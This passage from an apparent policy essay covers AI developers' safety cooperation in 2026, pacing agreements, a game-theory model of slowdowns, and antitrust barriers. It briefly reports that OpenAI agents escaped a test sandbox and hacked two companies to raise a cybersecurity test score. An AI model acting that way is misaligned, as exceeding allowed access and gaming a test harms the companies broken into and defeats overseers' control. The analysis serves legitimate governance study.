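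| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Early access to a restricted model, from Anthropic only | Answers for training a competing model | Contracts and the power to withdraw access |
| Planned standards authority | Reports and test results, probably to the authority | Time and money saved on safety work | Outside pressure, with enforcement undecided |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Support for broad principles | Good publicity at little cost | Reputation |

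What developers share broadly fits the prediction that they will cooperate most readily where they have the least to gain from cheating. Their only lasting exchange consists mainly of warnings about attacks. Two of them have tested each other's models, but only models that customers could already buy. Common standards are still being planned. In September 2026 several chief executives called for a slowdown, but they had no binding agreement to carry one out.

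Felstead's list of ways for developers to work together includes sharing computing power for safety research, jointly building models for use in safety tests, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The arrangements above include none of these, all of which would require much more money, access or restraint than a jailbreak warning does. Anthropic does use computing power from Musk, but it rents it commercially.

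The Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities as well as attacks, and the Forum says in its progress update that members have shared the information the agreement covers. But the examples it gives are security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. This hints that members may rarely tell each other about dangerous capabilities in their own new models, as von Hippel's model predicts, though the Forum may have left out such examples because they were too sensitive to publish.

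This evidence gives the theory only limited support, because the theory predicts which kinds of cooperation will fail first, and none of these arrangements has publicly failed. The order in which developers started sharing doesn't show which kinds they will keep up longest. They may have begun with attack warnings because security professionals in other industries already exchanged them, or because lawyers considered other subjects riskier. Companies also choose which cooperation to announce, and they have reason to publicise the kinds that make them look responsible and reveal the least.

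### Do higher stakes lead to formal bodies?

In 2025, two companies ran an exercise directly with each other, and by 2026 there were plans for an authority with certified auditors. This change suggests that developers don't think trust and informal cooperation will be enough as the stakes rise. Jailbreaks are easy to check, but checking promises about unreleased models requires an inspector, preferably one who is independent of rival developers.

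This sequence has exceptions, however. The Forum's members had lawyers negotiate an agreement for the least demanding kind of sharing, whereas the Dumfries House Principles address some of the largest questions in AI with no formal mechanisms. Companies seem to want formal agreements when they are about to hand over something specific that could leak or get them into legal trouble, which they don't have to do to discuss human dignity.

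Outside pressure also explains much of the timing. The talks on a standards body followed security incidents at two of the three companies, and the White House told all three to agree. An anonymous former participant in the Forum's work, quoted by 李, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry. If public worry is the main motive, developers may lose interest when it fades. The nuclear operators' institute lasted partly because its regulator stayed in place after memories of Three Mile Island had faded.

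### What outsiders cannot see

Relational capital would be most valuable in exchanges that companies do not announce. A security engineer who discovers an attack might call a rival an hour later, or wait until her own company has fixed its model and issued a press release. Both would count as sharing, but only the people involved know how long the delay was, whether the warning was detailed enough to be useful, and whether the rival had returned earlier favours.

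Refusals are even harder to observe. If Google asked for details of a dangerous capability and OpenAI declined, neither would have much reason to tell anyone. Outsiders also can't compare the ten pairs of American developers, because the Forum describes its members as a group. Its public updates would read the same even if four members exchanged warnings every day while the other two mostly listened.

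The Forum could publish more without exposing any company's secrets. It could report how many warnings of each kind its members sent per quarter, how many members sent at least one, and how long recipients usually took to act on them. A count of warnings in the weeks before major releases would be especially useful. If the number fell sharply before each release, AI developers would be behaving like the aerospace engineers who stopped talking when a contract was at stake. If it stayed level, their cooperation would be stronger than the evidence from other industries suggests, at least for attack warnings. A separate count of warnings about dangerous capabilities would show whether cooperation was as strong when companies had more to gain by staying silent.

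## Can AI developers slow down together without a contract?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI here means a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

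OpenAI alone would decide which projects shared its values and how close they were to building AGI, so a rival could neither rely on its promise to stop competing with such a project nor easily accuse OpenAI of breaking it. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other leading developer.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards for its most capable models, has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Matching a rival's conduct can support cooperation, because a developer gains less by skimping on safeguards if it expects its rivals to do the same. But this provision also allows the least careful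 developer to lower the standard for the others.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Promises that depend on what rivals do have lasted better. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

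A conditional promise to slow down is easier to make than an unconditional one, and it protects a careful developer from being overtaken. But if every developer promises to slow down only once the others have, they can all keep their word without anyone slowing down.

### The call for pacing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

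The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They also thought the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

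Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, the day after that report. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the July break-ins showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

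Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons.
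3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported pacing. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Some forms of coordination would need the US government's support, but according to Claims Journal, President Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax".

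Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would preserve Anthropic's lead, while a limit on only the most capable models would let the others catch up. The leader's willingness to accept the second kind of limit is therefore a better test of its motives.

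### Which developers have slowed down?

OpenAI was the first to slow down. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after the July escape. A day later, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted, however, that AI developers had no formal agreement to do this.

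The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power has a commercial reason to train less for a while, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pause was due to caution.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude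 model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from teams that advance its models' capabilities.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic therefore accepts a wait on its own that is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if the rule applied to every developer. Competition probably explains much of the gap, although a company can also ask for a long period because it expects lawmakers to shorten it.

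On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also said that continuing to build smarter AI was imperative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models earlier in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

Two developers have slowed some training for weeks or months. Neither is known to have done so in exchange for a rival's restraint, so these delays show that a company will sacrifice something for safety, but not that developers can keep a promise to each other. The delays also came as development was speeding up. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes evidence from November that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

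### Five conditions for cooperation

Researchers at OpenAI analysed this problem seven years earlier. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that many AI companies would like to develop AI carefully but fear that a less careful rival will beat them to market. By "cooperation" they meant developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others would do the same, which need not involve slowing down. They identified five factors that make it more likely:

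- *High trust*: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: all of them gain a lot if they cooperate.
- *Low exposure*: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains little by cheating on the others.
- *Shared downside*: all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for a wider audience, illustrates low advantage with USB connectors. A manufacturer that ignored the standard would gain nothing, because its product would not fit most devices. Electronics makers in the European Union have low exposure because the law requires lead-free solder. A company that complies doesn't have to worry about a rival that refuses, since the rival can't sell there.

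Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gets 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 4 if both rush, 8 if it rushes alone and 0 if it is careful alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, the company gets 10*p* on average by being careful and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) by rushing. Being careful is therefore better if *p* is more than two thirds.

Shifting any one of the four payoffs by 2 in favor of care lowers the trust a developer needs in its rival from two thirds to a half. For example, the payoff from joint care could rise to 12, or the payoff from rushing alone could fall to 6. But if rushing alone brings 12 instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust in the rival makes being careful worthwhile.

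Askell and colleagues assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that this might be wrong. In many industries, later entrants do better because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. OpenAI also warned that when one company loses trust and stops cooperating, it can lead others to stop, while growing trust can draw others in. The analysis does not determine how large the risks must be before profit alone would lead companies to slow down, which takes a more precise model.

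### A race between two firms

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that want only profit would keep AI to a safe pace without a government forcing them. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far, so a year at full speed adds one unit and a year at half speed adds half a unit. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm.

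Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady rate *g* that neither firm controls. If *g* is 0.5, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. There is no risk unless the frontier is above the level of safety. While it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The risk may grow as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

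A firm's profit rises at a rate α (alpha) with each unit of its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β (beta) with each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance equally, their profits grow at α − β. Suppose this growth rate is 6 per cent a year when both race, firms discount future profits at *r* = 10 per cent a year, and *g* = 0.5.

At a discount rate *r*, a profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today. Two firms that advance together at the speed of safety face no risk, and their profits grow at 3 per cent. Joint pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14.3 years of current profit.

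If two firms race, their profits grow by 6 per cent a year, but they may lose everything. If racing adds a constant annual risk *h* of that loss above the safe level, it lowers the value of future profits as much as adding *h* to the discount rate would. Joint racing is then worth 1/(0.10 + *h* − 0.06) = 1/(0.04 + *h*), which equals the value of pacing when *h* is 3 per cent.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer to share, but not whether each would choose it. That takes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two cutoffs matter:

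- Pacing is an equilibrium if *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 3 per cent in the example.
- Racing is an equilibrium if *h* is at most (1 − *g*)α, which depends on α itself. If α is 0.10, so that β is 0.04, this cutoff is 5 per cent.

| Yearly risk (*h*) | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Which can be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 4% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
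| 6% | 10.0 | 14.3 | Only pacing |

The cutoffs come from what a firm loses by slowing down. A year at half speed leaves it with half a unit less capability. If both firms slow down, each loses about 3 per cent of its later profits, because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses about 5 per cent. Either way, it avoids at most one year's risk. If that risk is 4 per cent, slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the rival does too.

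A firm that slows down alone may not avoid any risk. If the two firms are level and its rival keeps racing, the rival sets the frontier and the danger grows as before. Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the risk by itself, and only until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a leader that considers pacing until a racing rival draws level. Pacing would earn it 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once.

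Below the lower cutoff, no threat can sustain a permanent joint slowdown, because a firm that races earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does. Above the lower cutoff and up to the upper one, a simple threat can sustain it. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either stops pacing. This is the self-enforcement condition again, with a joint race as the punishment.

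Patience matters less here than in the earlier example with δ. When *h* is constant, the discount rate drops out of both cutoffs, because an impatient firm cares less about both future growth and a future disaster. Patience favours pacing only if the risk rises as the frontier pulls further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to those later dangers.

Faster progress on safety helps in either case. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 2.4 and 4 per cent, so firms will slow down in response to smaller risks. Anthropic's transfer of staff to alignment could have this effect, especially if the company publishes what they learn. Using AI to speed up AI research could have the opposite effect. If safety advanced only a quarter as fast as a racing firm's capabilities, the cutoffs would rise to 4.5 and 7.5 per cent, and pacing would survive only if the firms also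 came to see the risk as higher.

### Can developers wait too long?

The example so far starts with the frontier level with safety. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that have already gone beyond that level. These firms have to stop until safety catches up, and while they wait they earn no growth and still face the danger from existing models.

Suppose the risk *h* is 4 per cent and the two firms are level. By the model's formulas, both firms do better to wait than to race and accept the danger only if safety would catch up in less than about two years. At a risk of 5 per cent, they would be willing to wait up to about three and a half years.

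Slowing down together is harder when one firm is ahead. Under the pacing strategy, the firm behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further at first, but it eventually stops and waits. A leader already far past the point of safety never stops. So developers who are willing to slow down this year might rationally refuse in two years, even if the yearly risk and their relationship are unchanged.

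Cooperation between firms can also make the world less safe. For some values of the parameters, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than they would by pacing. The firms would need to trust each other, because each lets the other go ahead and expects the same in return, but the public would face a risk that pacing would have avoided.

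### Hidden progress

Outsiders see the models a company sells, but the company may have been using a better one internally for months. Fudenberg and Koh add this secrecy to their analysis by assuming that new capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor risk, until the firm deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to slow down can then race unseen during the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

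In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag it can survive is about nine years at a risk of 4 per cent, four years at 3.5 per cent and nine months at 3.1 per cent. These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If the rates of growth, discounting and risk were all ten times as high, which may be closer to the pace of AI, the limits would be a tenth as long, or about 11 months, 5 months and 4 weeks respectively.

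Above the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing however long the lag is, but below the lower cutoff they can't, even if the lag is very short.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR embedded in the company. This is the first step in Amodei's plan. In November, Mowshowitz described OpenAI's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants in law: embedded evaluators, risk assessment, testing and auditing, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing.

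An evaluator helps rivals detect cheating sooner only if they quickly learn what it has found. If it reports only to the developer, or to the public months later, a developer that cheats still has time to build a lead. Anthropic had good reason to publicise its caution, yet it announced its own delay on the last day of the month in which training would have begun. A company that was secretly speeding up would take much longer to disclose it.

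### Where trust could decide the outcome

Fudenberg and Koh do not include trust in their model, and their theorem does not predict which equilibrium firms will choose in the middle region, where both are possible. Trust between AI developers would matter most there, but this is an inference from the model.

If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent, a developer earns more by racing even when it is certain its rival will pace. Confidence in the rival therefore gives it no financial reason to pace, although a developer that felt bound by its word might do so anyway. At 6 per cent, fear of disaster is the main reason to pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium, even between firms that distrust each other. At 4 per cent, each developer wants to do what the other does, so two firms with the same technology, risks and profits could end up racing or pacing depending only on what they expect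 of each other.

How much trust developers need depends on how soon they would discover a betrayal. Suppose each developer chooses between racing from the start and pacing until it sees its rival race. The risk is 4 per cent and the other numbers are as before. The table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will pace for pacing to be the better choice. These figures are calculated from the model's payoffs and do not appear in the paper.

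| Lag before a rival's progress becomes visible | Chance of the rival pacing that makes pacing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | Almost any chance |
| 1 year | 28% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 5 years | 77% |
| 9.3 years | Certainty |

If developers can see each other's progress immediately, one can try slowing down and go back to racing as soon as its rival does, so it risks almost nothing. Trust is then barely necessary, though someone still has to propose the slowdown. If progress stayed hidden for five years, a developer that trusted the wrong rival would fall far behind before it found out. Inspection and relational capital can therefore partly replace each other. Developers whose staff know and believe each other could manage with slower checks, while developers that distrust each other would need inspectors inside each other's buildings or an independent body that both accept.

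The evidence from 2026 fits the middle region fairly well, but does not prove that developers are in it. Several chief executives have said they want to slow down, their employees say no company can easily do so alone, and Anthropic is willing to wait alone for much less time than it wants everyone to wait. But developers below the lower cutoff might say much the same to please the public, and only their conduct would distinguish them from developers in the middle region. Nobody can place developers more precisely using *h*, the yearly risk of a disaster severe enough to end an AI company's profits, because its value is unknown.

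The July break-ins may have moved developers towards the middle region by raising their own estimates of the risk. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Executives who treated it as OpenAI's failure alone would raise their estimates much less and have less reason to slow down.

### What if there are more than two developers?

In the model, two firms can remove all the danger by agreeing to slow down. If a third firm keeps racing, it sets the frontier, and the two that slow down face nearly the same risk with smaller profits. Each developer therefore has to trust all its rivals at once.

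Suppose a developer thinks that each of four American rivals has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to a slowdown, independently of the others. The chance that all four will do so is only 41 per cent. By the rough standard of the two-firm table, this would be enough if cheating were detected within a year, but not if detection took two years. The chances are probably not independent, because a serious accident or a new law would affect all the companies. That makes it more likely that they will all cooperate or all fail to.

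Close ties among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may not help much, because an agreement to slow down would also depend on Meta and Musk's company, which have weaker ties to the other three.

Chinese developers are further behind, so American developers could slow down without them for a while and still set the frontier. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers slowed to half speed and Chinese developers continued at full speed, a lead of that size would last one to two years. The slowdown would reduce the risk during that time, but afterward Chinese developers would set the frontier.

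Amodei hoped to gain about one to two years of extra time. But to gain it, the American companies would have to be willing to give up their lead, and investors or the government might stop them well before it was gone. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, with each country as one of the two players. Each country would then have to control the speed of all its developers, which no voluntary agreement has yet done in the United States.

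*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to organise a slowdown that starts when tests find dangerous capabilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In the second, developers collectively agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, as in the first. The third would suit the middle region better, because an auditor can tell each developer about the others without any of them having to ask. This leaves open whether competition law would allow it.

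### Would developers agree on what is safe?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly how far safety has advanced. Real developers have no such measure, so they again face the problem of clarity and could honestly disagree about the limit. If both had agreed to race after any breach, such a disagreement could start a permanent race.

Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing on measurable limits, such as how long they must wait before using a new model to help train the next one. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is easier to check than a promise to keep pace with safety research, although a firm could wait the full period and do little safety work in the meantime. Developers would also need to meet regularly, as cartel members did, to revise the limits and settle small breaches. Researchers who know each other would more easily believe that a breach was a mistake.

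The model is too pessimistic in at least two ways. Its firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to society. The model also assumes that development has no direct cost, but training a frontier AI system is very expensive, so a real company saves money by waiting.

The assumption that a disaster would ruin both firms equally is too optimistic. If customers blamed only the company responsible, a developer would have less to fear from its rival's recklessness, and so less reason to reward that rival for showing restraint.

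Anthropic's next training run is due to begin in January 2027. If OpenAI or Google announced a delay before then and Anthropic extended its pause in response, this would be better evidence of conditional cooperation than any of the statements made in September. If Anthropic brought the run forward after a rival released a stronger model, this would suggest that it was willing to pause only while it was ahead.

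## Does competition law allow rivals to cooperate on safety?

Competition law covers informal understandings as well as written contracts, so AI developers can't avoid it by relying on trust. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, a US antitrust law, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. According to a Justice Department manual cited by Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, prosecutors in criminal cases under the Act have to show an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors, but not that the companies acted on it.

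Two safety chiefs who agree over lunch to hold back their next models could therefore break the law without signing anything. They can also lose legal protection by leaving the promise unwritten, because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research projects more lenient treatment in court only when the companies are making or carrying out a contract.

Competition law still allows companies to act alike if each decides independently. If Google read about Anthropic's six-week training delay in a newspaper and decided to wait as well, there would be no agreement. But if researchers at the two companies had discussed the delay beforehand, a plaintiff would cite their conversations as evidence of an agreement, so close ties can make even independent decisions look suspicious.

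OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company could breach competition law. Felstead points out that a promise to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI is unilateral and so raises little concern. But OpenAI also promised to start assisting that rival, which would presumably have to accept the help. A court could treat the resulting arrangement as an agreement to reduce competition.

### Can safety justify an agreement?

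American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". They examine the facts and weigh how an agreement harms competition against how it promotes it. Some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are so likely to do harm that courts condemn them as illegal per se (in themselves) without considering the companies' reasons.

A joint slowdown looks like a restriction on output, because rivals agree to stop developing or releasing products. Courts have made exceptions for industries that could not exist without such agreements. University sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can sell tickets to a match. AI developers would find it hard to claim this exception, since they already sell competing models without agreeing on when to release them.

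An agreement to slow down AI development might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was too dangerous for its industry. AI developers defending a slowdown would have to make a similar argument.

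Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A badly designed bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer, so the size of the possible harm is probably the better distinction, but no court is bound to accept it.

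The engineers' case is less of a threat to cooperation that leaves competition intact. Developers that warn each other about jailbreaks still compete on price and performance. They can argue that the warnings improve all their products, without having to argue that competition is dangerous.

### How risky is each kind of cooperation?

Felstead thinks rivals are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing each other's models or sharing accident reports. The table rates all four kinds of safety cooperation, and the ratings for standards and unreleased models are judgements based on the same principles.

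| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks and accidents | Low | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
| Testing each other's models | Low for models on sale, higher for unreleased ones | Letting testers work out a rival's commercial plans |
| Setting common standards | Low to moderate | Rules that shut out smaller companies or delay everyone's releases |
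| Slowing down together | High | A firm commitment to restrict development or sales |

The forms of cooperation in which a developer could gain more by cheating generally also carry more legal risk. A joint slowdown requires the most trust and is also the most likely to be illegal.

According to Felstead, the four designs in *Coordinated Pausing* carry different antitrust risks. Voluntary pauses raise little concern as long as the companies have no understanding with each other to pause, and a legally required pause would not violate antitrust law. A negotiated agreement to pause could be illegal per se. A shared auditor would be easier to defend, especially if it used objective tests. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, which resembles a joint restriction on output.

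Felstead also points out that a pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify each other of dangers, verify compliance and punish cheating, but that each of these measures also helps prove that an agreement exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown is easier to sustain when firms see each other's progress quickly. Inspections would help them do that, but would also produce evidence for a plaintiff.

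Developers could still be sued under antitrust law even if the federal government favored their cooperation on safety. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the federal law, but state attorneys general, customers and competitors can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a two-month delay cost business customers $500 million and a court found it illegal, the developers could owe $1.5 billion.

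### Who wants an exemption?

Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption in September 2026 so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. OpenAI saw no need for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as competitors that help each other with safety, Claims Journal reports. The two positions may conflict less than they appear to, because Lehane was discussing safety cooperation in general, most of which is probably lawful, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

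*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane (Just Security, August 2026), makes the most detailed case for changing the law. They want Congress to create a safe harbour, a defined set of activities that antitrust law would not punish. They are not neutral, because they had developed such a proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors of a bill now before Congress.

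One example is government testing. A recent executive order asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days if their rivals did the same, but any company that did so alone would lose two months of sales. An agreement among them would solve this problem, but it might be an illegal restriction on output.

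Schnabel and Crane would welcome guidance from the federal agencies but think it would not be enough, because it would not stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. They cite the example of cybersecurity, where the two agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law that explicitly protected such sharing.

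The agencies can also easily withdraw guidance. They published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement. CEI, a free-market research group, was among those that requested a safe harbour for AI safety and security.

A developer can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue over it. The department may answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers avoid this procedure because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before. A favourable letter does not prevent the department from suing later, and it often takes months to arrive.

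Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Reuters). He argued that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, but by October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

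Ferguson may be more open to guidance. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Ferguson voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, although his reasons may not apply to AI.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked them how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It quotes their answers anonymously and doesn't give the number of respondents, so it is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts accept them.

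Several respondents thought the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it as the technology changes. That flexibility also makes guidance unreliable for a company planning years ahead.

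Their preference for guidance makes more sense for sharing information than for slowing down. One respondent doubted that the engineers' case allows a court to weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, developers would need a new law to make a joint slowdown legally safe, because the agencies can't overrule the Supreme Court, even if they promise not to sue.

### The Banks and Schiff proposal

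Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create such an exemption on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, copying or weaponising AI in a way that threatens national security
- AI that substantially helps someone make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon
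- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- people losing much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these dangers
- break-ins that could lead to such dangers or that benefit one of the four countries

Under the bill, companies could share information about these risks and help each other with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. The bill covers start-ups as well as large developers.

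The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove they qualified for it. They would need to show that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls on its use. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement, even one made in good faith, if it was likely to make the covered risks worse overall.

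The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) stresses that developers are the first to notice foreign companies copying their models, but hesitate to coordinate a response. The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against such copying. The bill would also protect a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which the administration strongly opposes.

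Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of larger bills. In the House, Representative Bob Latta offered a version that also covered coordinated delays (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In the Senate, Schiff and Banks filed an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. Claims Journal also reported in September, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the Banks and Schiff proposal was in the bill.

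The exemption has not become law, and Claims Journal described the odds of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year as slim. By then, Amodei's essay had made this technical provision about sharing threat information part of a public argument over slowing AI down. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill.

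### Europe's rules

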